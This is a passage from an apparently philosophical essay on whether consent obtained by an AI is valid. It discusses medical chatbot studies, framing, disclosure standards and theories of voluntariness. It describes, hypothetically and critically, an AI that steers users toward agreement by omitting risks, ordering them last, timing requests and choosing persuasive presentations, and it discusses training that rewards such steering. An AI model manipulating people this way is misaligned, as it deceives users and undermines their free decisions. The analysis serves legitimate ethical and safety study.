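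This matters for training because companies use human preferences to shape how assistants behave. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, a system that predicts which reply people would prefer, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Using it to select replies did not change the rate of such behaviour much, which suggests that training on preferences neither makes the problem much worse nor removes it.

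### Tests on consent itself

Medicine has the most direct evidence on AI and consent, but there is little of it. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) found 33 studies, of which 18 tested AI answers to patients' questions, ten tested consent documents written by AI, and only five tested AI that helped to obtain consent from patients.

Studies of AI-assisted medical consent have had mostly encouraging results. In one trial, patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure better than patients for whom a physician led the consent process. In another, doctors thought that men who had used a chatbot before discussing a vasectomy understood it better, and their consultations were about three minutes shorter. Patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied. Better understanding helps to meet the information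 condition, but these results do not show whether the way the AI presented a treatment changed anyone's answer.

Some of the studies could not have detected whether an AI changed what patients agreed to. *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, a pilot randomized trial, counted only participants who completed the surgery, so its results would have left out anyone who talked to ChatGPT and then decided against the operation. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* measured hip-replacement patients' satisfaction with how informed they felt. People can feel well informed after a one-sided account, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that nobody steered them.

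*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, describes a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery. AI editing shortened the sentences and improved two measures of readability, but reviewers rated the edited descriptions of risk lower than the originals. Patients may agree more easily to a simpler form partly because it gives them fewer reasons to hesitate.

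Researchers have tested *RESPECT*, a conversational system for consent to research rather than treatment, for accuracy, safety and the views of the people involved. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* announces a 2026 case study by other researchers that addresses steering directly, looking at language models nudging people to join clinical trials. The study recommends prohibiting wording designed to recruit people, but this recommendation doesn't show how much such wording affects their decisions.

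No published experiment seems to have compared how many people agree when an AI asks for the same real permission neutrally and persuasively, whether for data use, control over accounts, treatment or research. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a randomized trial that did not involve AI, used a similar design. It presented a request for real research consent as text alone or with one of three kinds of video. In every group, between 84% and 87% of those who agreed understood the request well. A test of an AI would need to vary the persuasion in the same way and also record refusals.

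Ethics may be a larger obstacle to this research than method. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements partly because researchers may not inflict real harm on participants. It would be indefensible to steer patients towards an unsuitable operation to count how many agree. Researchers could still test permissions that people can easily take back, such as letting an app read a calendar.

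### From a purchase to a permission

A reader who ends up with a sponsored novel has at worst made a poor purchase, whereas Ines would release someone from a duty towards her if she gave her AI authority over her savings. People may be more careful about giving up their rights than about choosing a book, or they may be less careful, as they often are with frequent permission prompts. The experiments on shopping and opinion can't show which is more common.

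The stakes were also small. The books cost $7.40 on average, the investment bonus was about a dollar, and Sabour and colleagues used only imaginary problems. With her savings at risk, Ines would presumably think harder than someone picking a free book. She might also rely more on advice, especially from an assistant that has served her well for years. Each experiment lasted a single session, so we can learn little from them about that kind of trust.

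There is also no single figure for AI persuasion that could be applied to consent. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, success in one domain did not predict success in another, and participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

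Averages also don't show how much Ines's own answer would vary, which would matter most to her. Sponsored choices rose from 22% with the search page to 61% with the persuasive chatbot, so at least 39 people in every 100 would have chosen differently depending on which one they used. But each participant used only one. Some of those who resisted the chatbot might have given in to a different pitch, and others might have resisted every pitch it could make. An AI that selects its presentation for one person exploits this variation, which is hard to measure because hearing one pitch can change how a person responds to the next.

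## Is consent valid if everything the AI said was true?

Suppose Ines's AI asks to invest her savings. It truthfully tells her that most of her savings earn almost no interest, that the funds it would use have grown over the past ten years, and that she can cancel at any time. She says yes. The AI knows from her messages that she has to pay for a new roof in spring, but it does not mention that a fund could be worth less by then. Whether her consent is valid depends on what the AI had to tell her and what she had to understand.

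### What the asker must say and what the person must grasp

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich separate these two requirements in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. They think a person needs to understand only three things: that he is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what the other person is asking him to permit. If a doctor asks to "draw your blood" and her patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his yes does not permit her to use a needle.

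Vincent's case is harder. He agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy. She offers to show him the equipment, but he is squeamish and doesn't look. He imagines the thin needle used for a blood test, but she uses a much larger one, which he would have refused. Millum and Bromwich think that whether his consent is valid depends on what he and the doctor communicated. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he permitted the large one, whatever he pictured. If he took it to mean the thin kind and she meant the large kind, they failed to communicate and his consent is invalid.

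Ines passes this test, because she knows that the AI will move her money into funds. If her consent is flawed, the flaw lies in what the AI disclosed. Millum and Bromwich explain such failures as they explain the osteopath's silence about the danger to Diego's neck. They say an asker takes illegitimate control of a person's decision if she withholds a fact that she has reason to think he would find relevant.

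Someone asking for consent does not have to guess everything that might matter to the other person. Millum and Bromwich imagine Miguel, a cancer patient whose oncologist asks him to agree to an experimental injection. If Miguel is terrified of beards and the lead researcher has one, his consent is still valid, because the oncologist had no reason to suspect that the beard mattered. But an AI that has read someone's messages for years will often have reason to suspect such things, so on this view its duty to disclose grows with its knowledge of the person. A bank clerk could honestly sell Ines the same fund without mentioning her roof, but her AI could not.

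Faden and Beauchamp's account of consent as autonomous authorization is more demanding, because the person must actually understand whatever is material to her decision. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, points out that many research subjects go on believing, even after a careful explanation, that the study will give them care chosen for their own good. If this "therapeutic misconception" invalidates consent, as their account implies, researchers have been violating their subjects' rights on a vast scale for years. O'Neil thinks responsibility for a mistake must at some point pass to the person who makes it.

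O'Neil also finds a gap in Millum and Bromwich's view. Suppose a researcher sincerely tells a cancer patient that a drug might help him, when she ought to have known that the trial dose is too small to work. She isn't controlling him, since she doesn't know she is misinforming him, but his consent still seems invalid. Millum and Bromwich's view would also excuse an AI that passed on a falsehood because nobody had checked it.

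### Lies about deal-breakers

Tom Dougherty argues that deceiving someone into sex invalidates their consent if the deception conceals a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made them refuse, however trivial it seems to others. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) illustrate this with Riya, who pretends to like Owen's favourite band because he would not otherwise sleep with her. Dougherty reasons that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. Owen meant to permit sex with a fan of the band, so his consent did not cover sex with Riya.

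Bromwich and Millum agree that Owen's consent is invalid, but they reject the explanation because it would let unknown deal-breakers invalidate consent even when nobody has lied. Dougherty himself discusses a case in which Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that her consent is invalid and says that Candace's ignorance excuses her.

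Bromwich and Millum object that Dougherty's view would make people check too much before relying on consent. People who have good reason to doubt someone's consent must check it. A doctor, for example, has to find out whether a patient with a head injury can make decisions, even if that takes hours. Two near-strangers after a first date can be fairly sure that each has some deal-breaker the other doesn't know about, so on Dougherty's view they would have to ask each other questions for at least an hour. His view also implies that a woman who knowingly sleeps with a married man, and then feels guiltier than she expected, never consented. It implies too that if someone lies to her about being married and she later finds that she doesn't mind, her consent becomes valid after the fact.

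Bromwich and Millum's own explanation is again control. Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him, or pretend to be collecting for child refugees, whom she knows he worries about. Either way, she would get his agreement by means she has no right to use. Candace could not have controlled Courtney like this, because she knew no more about the skis than Courtney did.

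Neil Manson has argued that such control comes in degrees. On his view, consent remains valid despite a lie about a weak deal-breaker, one that would not have mattered if the person's life had gone slightly differently. Bromwich and Millum reply that a lie that changes a close decision determines the outcome just as surely as one that changes a firm decision. If they are right, an AI that deceived people only when they were nearly persuaded would have no better excuse than one that deceived people who were firmly opposed.

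Deception doesn't require a false statement. Bromwich and Millum describe a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. Everything she says is true, but she has deceived her patient because he will assume the list is complete. Ines's AI would deceive her in the same way if it listed the plan's drawbacks but left out the one most likely to stop her from agreeing.

### A 10% chance of failure or a 90% chance of success

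People are more likely to agree to an operation if the doctor says it has a 90% chance of success than if she says it has a 10% chance of failure. The usual explanation is loss aversion. People give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and "failure" makes them think about what they could lose. The wording may also be a hint, since a patient could reasonably assume that a doctor who talks about success favors the operation. If an AI chose the word "success" only because it predicted that the patient would then agree, the hint would mislead the patient even though the figure was correct.

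*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024) describes and disputes a paradox that Jason Hanna finds in cases where the wording of a true statement affects whether someone consents. A patient agrees to surgery when her doctor says it has a 90% survival rate, but would have refused if the doctor had said it had a 10% mortality rate. Both descriptions are accurate and morally relevant. Her agreement suggests that she has waived her right not to be operated on, but her willingness to refuse under the other description suggests that she hasn't. Hanna doubts that something as trivial as wording could settle whether the surgeon may operate. He concludes that her consent does not settle it, and that doctors should use framing to nudge patients towards the medically better option.

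*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that people often agree to things for trivial reasons, such as how someone smells. If a customer orders salad but would have ordered steak had the waiter mentioned it, he still can't refuse to bring her the salad. If arbitrary influences invalidated consent, anyone who decided irrationally would lose the right to decide. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* also denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice is enough to invalidate consent.

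The waiter is an easy case because he has no reason to prefer the salad. The paper's salesman is a harder one. He knows that the buyer responds to positive wording, so he says that 90% of his couches last over five years. The sale still seems valid. In medicine, however, the paper assumes a doctor who acts in good faith and steers patients towards what they want. It concedes that, on theories that judge autonomy by how well a choice fits the person's desires, steering a patient away from what she wants would undermine her consent. A designer can't assume such good faith from an AI whose task goes better if the user agrees.

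Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, takes a position between these two by comparing framing with ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how risky cycling is. Surgery requires informed consent because the stakes are high and patients can't easily learn the facts for themselves. Chwang argues that wherever ignorance invalidates consent, framing does too. Ines's decision is more like surgery than like buying a bicycle. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* objects that buying a house is also a high-stakes decision, and an estate agent's framing doesn't invalidate the sale.

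Faden and Beauchamp suggested that doctors give patients both the survival rate and the mortality rate. Chwang doubts that this works, because a patient may focus on whichever comes first. "90% survival, 10% mortality" and "10% mortality, 90% survival" are therefore two new frames. A pie chart avoids the words, but a patient who notices red more than blue might answer differently if the designer swapped the colours. No version is neutral in the sense of revealing what the patient really wants.

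Chwang would therefore try to reduce the patient's susceptibility to framing, rather than change the wording, until she would give the same answer to any version. A doctor could explain framing effects to her at length, or ask her to write down the pros and cons of each option and the information that mattered most. Chwang cites a study in which such a questionnaire eliminated framing effects in medical decisions. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* is sceptical, citing a lack of evidence that teaching people about their biases cures them. If patients remain susceptible after a thorough explanation, Chwang thinks an honest attempt may be enough if the point of consent is to give them a fair chance to refuse, rather than to ensure a fully rational decision.

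A patient AI could do this better than a busy doctor, and it would be worth doing. In the model of Ines's choice, the more people gave the same answer to every presentation, the more a yes regained its value as evidence. But Chwang's cure deals only with different ways of giving the same information, so it would not help Ines notice a fact the AI had left out.

### Choosing among true statements

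An AI can leave things out unintentionally. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT's answers about spinal surgery covered only 48% of the standard consent form's content, although they added 22% new detail. In another study, two chatbots answered questions about eye conditions, and neither gave information on adverse events.

Order and emphasis are harder to judge because every request has them. Some fact has to come first, and an honest speaker will usually start with what she thinks matters most. Tone can shift the emphasis without changing any fact. In one study that Dababneh and colleagues review, AI-written leaflets about four common pain medicines had a more positive tone than the traditional leaflets, which were more serious. Experts rated both as equally accurate.

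Technical language or too much information can hide a fact as effectively as silence. In an experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them. O'Neil remarks that it would not have been enough to tell the patients that the injections contained "live neoplastic cells". The term is accurate, but few of them would have understood it.

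Timing matters because people need a chance to think about what they hear. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), a study of British attitudes to AI in surgical consent, cites a survey of 550 surgeons in which 49% finished their consent discussions within ten minutes. Doctors often hold these discussions on the morning of the operation, when a patient who learns of a new risk has little chance to go home and think it over. Doctors do this because they are busy, but an AI could choose a time that leaves little chance to think because people are more likely to agree then.

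*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires the asker to disclose a relevant fact in a way the person can use when deciding. An AI fails this test if it puts a risk on page thirty or mentions it as Ines boards a plane. The test is less helpful with order and emphasis, because we have to decide how much a risk matters before we can say that the AI mentioned it too late or too quietly. Applying a ban on lies takes the same judgement, because whether a list misleads depends on what a listener would expect it to include.

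### Who decides what matters?

Medical ethics has three standards for what someone asking for consent must disclose. The professional standard requires what practitioners normally tell people, the reasonable-person standard requires what a reasonable person would want to know, and the individual standard requires what this particular person would want to know. British law used to leave disclosure to doctors' professional judgement, under the 1957 case *Bolam*. As *Is Consent-GPT valid?* explains, that changed with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Doctors must now discuss with patients which risks matter to them, given their circumstances and values.

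In Ines's case, a professional standard would probably require a general warning that funds can lose value. But household AIs have no settled profession, so normal practice might be whatever their makers chose. Under a reasonable-person standard, someone has to decide what reasonable savers care about, and that person might not think of a saver who lies awake whenever her fund falls.

The individual standard would cover both the roof and the sleepless nights, and an AI with years of Ines's messages could meet it better than any human adviser because it could learn from them which facts matter to her. But it could also learn which facts would make her refuse. If the AI applies the standard itself, it decides what to disclose, even though its task goes better if she agrees. None of the three standards determines whether the AI should say "90% success" or "10% failure", because both give the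 same information.

### Consent-GPT

Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Consent-GPT*, consider giving a chatbot much of the work of getting consent to surgery. A patient who had already chosen an operation in principle would talk to the chatbot whenever she liked in the weeks before surgery. It would explain the procedure, answer her questions and send a transcript to her surgeon, who would confirm her consent on the day and remain responsible for it.

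In many hospitals, junior doctors now obtain patients' consent, often without proper preparation. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 57% had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure to them, and 73% had never been supervised while obtaining consent. Allen and colleagues think a chatbot would probably do better, and that doctors may be obliged to use one if the evidence supports this.

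There is a strong case for using AI to explain treatment to patients, because it can repeat an explanation as often as a patient needs, at any hour, adjust the risks to her age and health, and ask questions to check that she has understood. In trials, AI help improved patients' understanding of risks. Dababneh and colleagues also describe a test in which ChatGPT simplified its own urology material from a twelfth-grade reading level to between seventh and eighth grade while keeping its quality high. In another study, 94% of patients found GPT-4's answers about radiotherapy easy to understand, although a readability formula rated them as difficult. These are older models, and current ones can probably do better.

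Understanding also protects people against steering, because omissions have less influence on someone who can ask what happens if she does nothing and get an honest answer. Allen and colleagues publish a simulated conversation in which a patient called Jane is unsure about being sterilised but does not want to upset her partner. The chatbot tells her that the decision should be primarily about her and mentions less permanent options, whereas a junior doctor with only ten minutes might well have moved on to the consent form.

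The same demonstration shows how easily a chatbot can leave out a fact. Its opening explanation lists infection, bleeding and several other risks, but not pain. It doesn't mention that Jane may have some pain during recovery until she complains that it never told her.

Allen and colleagues discuss accuracy, trust, privacy, patients who click through without reading, and who is responsible for mistakes. They do not list the possibility that a chatbot could use accurate information to steer patients towards a yes. They mention as a benefit that an earlier system shortened the time from referral to completed consent by 11 days. Some of the time saved surely came from less waiting, but a hospital that trained its chatbot to get consent quickly would also be training it to discourage hesitation.

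The transcript is a real safeguard because it lets the surgeon check whether the chatbot mentioned a particular risk. But *Is Consent-GPT valid?* warns that clinicians under pressure may rely on the AI so much that they don't examine what it told the patient. A single transcript also shows only how the chatbot presented the information to one patient. Auditors would have to compare many transcripts to find out whether it mentions risks later to patients it predicts will refuse. That would be practical with a chatbot but almost impossible with junior doctors, whose conversations usually aren't recorded.

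In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 376 people in Britain read the same consent conversation, which the researchers attributed to a surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI. About 88% agreed that the patient's consent was valid when the AI had obtained it, compared with 96% for the junior doctor and 98% for the surgeon. About 60% said they would be satisfied with the AI process, compared with more than 90% for either doctor, even though the AI's patient had two weeks to ask questions and the doctors' patients had ten minutes.

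Disclosure made much more difference than whether the AI or the surgeon had asked for consent. When the AI had asked and a complication occurred, median support for suing the hospital was 20 out of 100 if the AI had mentioned the complication beforehand and 81 if it had not. When the surgeon had asked, the figures were 10 and 75. People were judging a fixed conversation, so the results don't show what they would think of a chatbot that had chosen its words to suit the patient.

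*Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) asks whether chatbots should also obtain consent to clinical trials, where misunderstandings are especially hard to correct. Millum and Bromwich describe a version of Miguel's case in which the oncologist carefully explains all the known risks. A week after agreeing, Miguel tells her that the injection must be safe because she is a doctor. A chatbot could have revealed this belief before he agreed by asking him to describe the risks in his own words. His description would have shown that he was about to decide without taking them into account, which would have given the chatbot good reason to explain them again before accepting his yes.

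## Can voluntary consent be defined without moral judgement?

Suppose Ines's AI tells her everything that matters, including that a fund could lose part of her roof money before spring, and she understands it. But the AI chose its wording and timing because it predicted they would get her to agree. Her consent meets the information condition and she is competent, so any flaw must be in the voluntariness condition. If a designer could measure control by others, they could write a consent rule without first deciding which influences are fair.

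### Control as a plain fact

A *value-neutral account* defines voluntariness by psychological or causal facts alone. Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) defend one in *The concept of voluntary consent*. On their view, an action is voluntary if the person performs it intentionally and is substantially free from controlling influences. Ines meets the first condition if she means to sign. They do not require authenticity, so a cautious person who agrees to something out of character can still act voluntarily. Hard circumstances can undermine voluntariness, depending on the details and on the person's psychological capacities.

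Almost everything then depends on what counts as controlling. O'Neil reviews several answers from people who share this approach. The strictest treats any payment that gets someone to join a study as excessive pressure. O'Neil finds this view puzzling, since we don't say that people who take other risky jobs for the money do so involuntarily, and suspects it was influenced by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that subjects should take part because they identify with the goals of the research. On milder versions, an influence is controlling if it leaves the person no reasonable alternative, or only unacceptable ones. "Reasonable" and "unacceptable" sound like evaluations, though a defender could say that they refer only to the person's own preferences.

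Nelson and colleagues also propose measuring control with the Decision Making Control Instrument, which asks people how far they felt in control of a decision. But people can report only the influences they notice, and they are poor judges of what affected their decisions. The same problem affects other questionnaires. For *Voluntariness of Consent to Research: A Preliminary Empirical Investigation*, Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman interviewed 88 people who had joined clinical trials. Thirty-one reported an offer, three reported pressure and none reported a threat. Of the 85 who rated how voluntary their decision was, 73 gave it the highest score. The researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected influences that participants didn't recognise.

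Such failures may be normal with a persuasive AI. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers who talked to the unlabelled persuader chose a book it was promoting, but fewer than a quarter reported any bias. Ines would probably give her decision the highest score too, whether or not the AI had steered her. This is an objection to the questionnaire rather than the definition, because an influence could control her without her noticing. But anyone applying the definition would then need another way to find out when that has happened.

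### Two offers for a sofa

In *Voluntary Consent*, Wertheimer (2012) argues that no value-neutral concept of voluntariness can explain when and why consent is invalid. He argues that we need a *moralized account*, on which consent is involuntary only if the influence behind it was wrongful.

A stranger offers Ines $20,000 for an old sofa worth $200. She had meant to keep it, but she can't seriously consider refusing. The stranger has settled her answer about as firmly as anyone could by naming that price, yet the sale is plainly valid. O'Neil makes the same point with an example in which researchers offer a financially secure person far more than enough to compensate for the risks of a study. That person may have no reasonable alternative to accepting, but only because the offer is so good.

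The value-neutral account can accommodate this case by counting pressure as excessive only if the alternatives are unacceptable. Ines's alternative was acceptable, since she was doing fine with her sofa. But O'Neil points out that a cancer patient accepts chemotherapy only because the alternative, death, is unacceptable, and nobody thinks this invalidates her consent.

On the moralized account, the sofa sale is valid because Ines could have refused the offer, kept the sofa and been no worse off than before. O'Neil explains that, on this view, creating a new option never makes consent involuntary, however attractive the option is. Wertheimer makes the same point about offers in the title of a 2013 commentary, *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*.

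Suppose a second stranger offers $200 for the sofa and says he will scratch Ines's car if she refuses. The repair would cost her $100 and take a morning. She could refuse without much hardship, but she gives in. This stranger puts far less pressure on her than the first one did, yet his purchase is the one that seems invalid, so ranking the two sales by pressure alone would put them in the wrong order. His purchase seems invalid because she had a right to keep both the sofa and an undamaged car, and his threat took away that option.

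Not everyone would accept this verdict on the second sale. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, thinks that a threat invalidates consent only if it is both illegitimate and controlling, and that a threat is not controlling if someone could reasonably be expected to resist it. In his example, a robber says, "Your money or I mock you!", and the victim could hardly claim to have been forced to hand over the money.

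The example works partly because it is hard to imagine anyone giving up a wallet to avoid mockery. But if the robber knew that this victim had suffered years of bullying and could not bear any more, it would be odd to say that the money now belonged to the robber. An AI that has read someone's messages for years may likewise know exactly which small pressures she can't stand. Millum's threshold, how much pressure a person could *reasonably be expected* to resist, is also a standard for how firm people ought to be rather than a psychological measurement, so it brings back some of the judgement that a value-neutral account was supposed to avoid.

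Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, avoids the dispute about weak threats by comparing two cases with equal pressure. A customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one case, he tells the owner that he will stop coming unless he is let in, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he says that he will spread false rumours, which would cost the club the same amount. The owner lets him in both times. The consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although the owner has the same incentives and the same ability to think about them. The only difference is that the customer is entitled to take his business elsewhere but not to slander the club.

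This seems to refute any account that relies only on the amount of pressure. Nelson and colleagues could reply that the owner acts equally voluntarily in both cases, and that the second consent fails for a separate, moral reason. That would save their definition, but a designer who built it into an AI would still not know when a yes gives permission.

Pressure from third parties raises the same difficulty. Millum imagines a thug who threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop him, and she asks for the tattoo as the lesser evil. In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2021) argues that her consent is valid because the tattooist did not use the threat to obtain it, even though the threat motivated her. Millum thinks her consent is invalid but the tattooist may go ahead anyway, since this is the best decision the two of them can reach together.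 Neither defence would work if the tattooist had sent the thug, though she would be just as frightened. In *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, Kiener (2020) concludes more generally that voluntariness cannot be a purely psychological concept.

The moralized account helps Ines less than one might hope. In the version O'Neil describes, consent to research is involuntary if and only if the person gives it because the researcher wrongfully removed, or wrongfully refused to provide, an option the person would have preferred. For example, a researcher promises a subject $100 for each of four stages. The subject wants to leave after two, but the researcher breaks the promise and says the subject will get $400 for finishing and nothing for stopping. If the subject stays only for that reason, his consent to the last two stages is involuntary.

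Ines's AI has removed none of her options. She can leave her savings where they are at no extra cost, so on this version her consent is voluntary however carefully the AI chose its words. O'Neil would deal with the wording separately, under *impairment*, which covers interference with a person's ability to recognise her situation and respond to it. One example is a doctor who uses the fact that patients find it hard to refuse doctors. It is still an open question whether late-evening timing or a well-placed sentence interferes in the same way.

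### External, intentional, illegitimate and causal

The three researchers who surveyed trial participants also wrote the best-known attempt to turn a moralized account into a practical test, *Voluntariness of Consent to Research: A Conceptual Model* (2009). They take it from the law of informed consent, which presumes that a decision is voluntary unless there is evidence that someone interfered with it. On their test, an influence makes a decision involuntary only if it meets all of four conditions:

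- **External.** The influence must come from outside the person. The US Supreme Court upheld the confession of a man who said that hallucinated voices had made him confess, because there was no evidence that the police had coerced him.
- **Intentional.** Someone must be trying to influence the choice. Poverty or a lack of other treatment can weigh heavily on a decision, but if that made it involuntary, no poor person could agree to take part in research.
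- **Illegitimate.** The person exerting the influence must have no right to act in this way "according to generally accepted moral norms".
- **Causally linked to the choice.** If a doctor threatens a patient who had already meant to join the study, the threat is reprehensible, but the patient's decision is still voluntary.

The test does not require the influence to be strong, so it would invalidate the sale of the sofa to the man who threatened to scratch the car. The offer of $20,000 would pass, since Appelbaum and colleagues consider offers usually legitimate. They make an exception for offers large enough to make someone ignore or undervalue the risks, but say there is no agreement on how large that is.

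The third condition requires most of the moral judgement, and they explain it by comparing a spouse with a physician. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he enters a study that treats his drinking, because spouses are generally free to end a marriage and have wide latitude to influence each other. A physician must not tell a patient that she will stop treating him unless he enters the study, because she has taken responsibility for his care and owes him loyalty. The two threats differ because of the norms of marriage and medicine, even though the husband may well find his wife's harder to resist.

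These norms are clear in the two examples, but they vary between places and can be wrong. Millum mentions a woman in rural Nigeria who, when researchers asked her to join a study of hypertension, said her husband made those decisions. If most people around her accept his authority, the test would seem to count pressure from him as legitimate. Appelbaum and colleagues could avoid this by replacing generally accepted norms with correct ones, but an ethics committee, or an AI, would then have to work out which norms are correct.

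Ines's case easily meets the external condition. It meets the causal one if she would have refused a different presentation, although someone has to choose which alternative to compare. An AI that manages her money and reads her messages has surely taken on some responsibility for her affairs, which makes it more like the physician than the wife. On that reading, it isn't permitted to use what it knows about her moods to get her agreement. But household AIs are too new to have generally accepted norms. Some users would be pleased if their AI waited for a good moment to raise a dull financial question, and others would be appalled.

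Appelbaum and colleagues also discuss people who feel pressure that nobody has applied. A patient may think that his doctor will be angry if he refuses, when she doesn't care either way. Legally his choice may still be voluntary, but Appelbaum and colleagues recommend that researchers look for such mistakes and correct them before obtaining consent. Similarly, Ines might fear that the AI will stop paying her bills properly if she says no. If the AI knows this and says nothing, it benefits from her fear just as it would if it had threatened her.

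Another worry is that a moralized account is circular. It says that consent is invalid when someone obtains it wrongfully, but we wanted to know which ways of obtaining it are wrong. Dougherty replies that we can explain why it is wrong to control people with threats of slander or violence without first asking about consent, and then use that explanation to show why the consent is invalid.

The answer is convincing for threats, because slander would be wrong whatever the customer wanted from the club owner. It is less convincing for wording. Putting a risk at the end of a message is not wrong in itself. If it wrongs Ines, it does so through its effect on her decision, and whether that effect is objectionable is what is in dispute. A designer can ban threats by looking up what people have a right not to suffer, but there is no comparable list for the order of sentences. The word "illegitimate"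 also appears in theories written specifically for this problem. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* lets medical staff assist a patient's decision-making, even by pushing her to consider evidence, but forbids them to "illegitimately control" it.

### Measuring how far the AI's choice fixes the answer

An engineer might still try to measure control directly, without asking Ines how she felt, by calculating how much her answer depends on the presentation the AI chooses. This is the highest probability of a yes under any available presentation minus the lowest. If Ines would say yes to one presentation with a probability of 90% and to the other with a probability of 10%, the AI's control over her answer is 80 points. At 100 points, the AI's choice determines her answer, and at zero it makes no difference.

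But this measure scores a sound argument as highly as a trick. Suppose Ines is only 10% likely to agree because she wrongly believes she could not withdraw her money for five years. The AI shows her the contract, which lets her withdraw within two days, and the probability rises to 90%. Another AI gets the same increase by asking her just after she has read a depressing bank statement. Both AIs have 80 points of control. Someone who ignores all evidence would even score zero, while someone who thinks carefully about every reason would count as highly "controlled" by anyone with good reasons to offer.

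A defender of the value-neutral account can reply that rational persuasion does not count as control. That requires a standard for good reasons, but perhaps not a moral one, since we can use logic and evidence to judge whether an argument is sound. The engineer could ask whether Ines's answer depends on the facts about the plan or only on what would help the AI with its task. The AI can't honestly use the contract argument if the contract ties up her money, whereas the depressing bank statement works just as well for a bad plan. In the earlier model, suitable plans were 70 percentage points more likely than unsuitable ones to get a yes when the AI used a single fixed request. The gap was only 12 points when the AI could choose among 20 presentations.

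This second measure seems more promising, though someone still has to say which plans suit Ines. It doesn't help with the nightclub, where the owner responds sensibly to the facts in both cases. Wertheimer's argument is therefore strongest for threats and offers, and weaker against a non-moral standard for how an AI presents information. Such a standard would need its own defence, because a yes that is poor evidence can still carry authority.

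### Does the AI have to mean it?

The four-part test requires the influence to be intentional. We can usually tell whether a doctor's or a wife's influence is intentional, but it is much less clear what "intentional" means for a system whose way of asking came from training.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. The paper stresses that this doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what the system does. Under Ashton's definition, one of the more exact ones the paper reviews, a system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An AI that compares 20 presentations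 and picks the one it expects to work meets all four conditions.

But the AI could have arrived at the same message to Ines, word for word, in other ways. Suppose the message mentions the risk in the last line. The AI may have predicted that this order would persuade her. Or it may have made no prediction, but learned the order because its developers rewarded it during training when users agreed, and users agreed more often when the risk came last. Or it may have picked up the habit from sales letters in its training data, or put the sentences in a random order.

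| Why the risk comes last | Intention | Optimization for agreement | Effect on her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI predicted that it would work on her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewarded agreement | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| The AI copied sales letters | Probably not | By the letters' writers | Yes |
| Chance | No | No | Yes |

A test based on intention may miss the second case. Carroll and colleagues explain that definitions like Ashton's are hard to apply without access to a system's goals and its model of the world, which are only implicit in language models. A company could then avoid the test by using a system that doesn't plan, even if years of being rewarded when people agreed had made the system just as persuasive. Carroll and colleagues also cite Marcia Baron's view that people can manipulate others without intending to, if they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about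 how they do it. That would describe a company that rewarded its system for getting agreement and never checked how the system got it.

Even between people, it seems that consent can be invalid when nobody intended to control the person who gave it. Dougherty describes a man who knows that he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He warns her out of concern, not to control her, but if she agrees in order to save her glasses, her consent is invalid. This case involves a penalty for refusing, so it doesn't show that innocently chosen wording would also invalidate consent.

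A test based only on effect would err in the other direction, by invalidating too much consent. Whatever order and timing the AI uses will affect some people's answers. Under this test, even an AI that ordered its sentences at random would invalidate the consent of anyone the order swayed. Similarly, Appelbaum and colleagues reject the view that poverty makes consent involuntary, because that view would leave too few people able to consent.

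For AI, the better test is optimization, meaning whether the message has this form because that form gets people to agree. Like the requirement of intention, this test is meant to exclude poverty, which doesn't exist in order to fill clinical trials, but it also covers training that rewarded agreement. It is also easier to investigate. Carroll and colleagues describe diagrams that trace the paths from a system's actions to its reward. For Ines's AI, one path runs from the presentation to her answer, then to the return on her savings, and then to the reward, so the system has an incentive to influence her answer.

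A system with an incentive to get a yes may not act on it, because it may never have hit on the wording that gets one during training. A developer could check by retraining the system with simulated users who refuse whenever the risk comes last. If the system then moves the risk to the top, where it puts the risk must depend on getting a yes. The sales letters are harder to deal with, because their writers kept the phrases that sold things long before the AI existed, so the developer's records would contain no reward for agreement.

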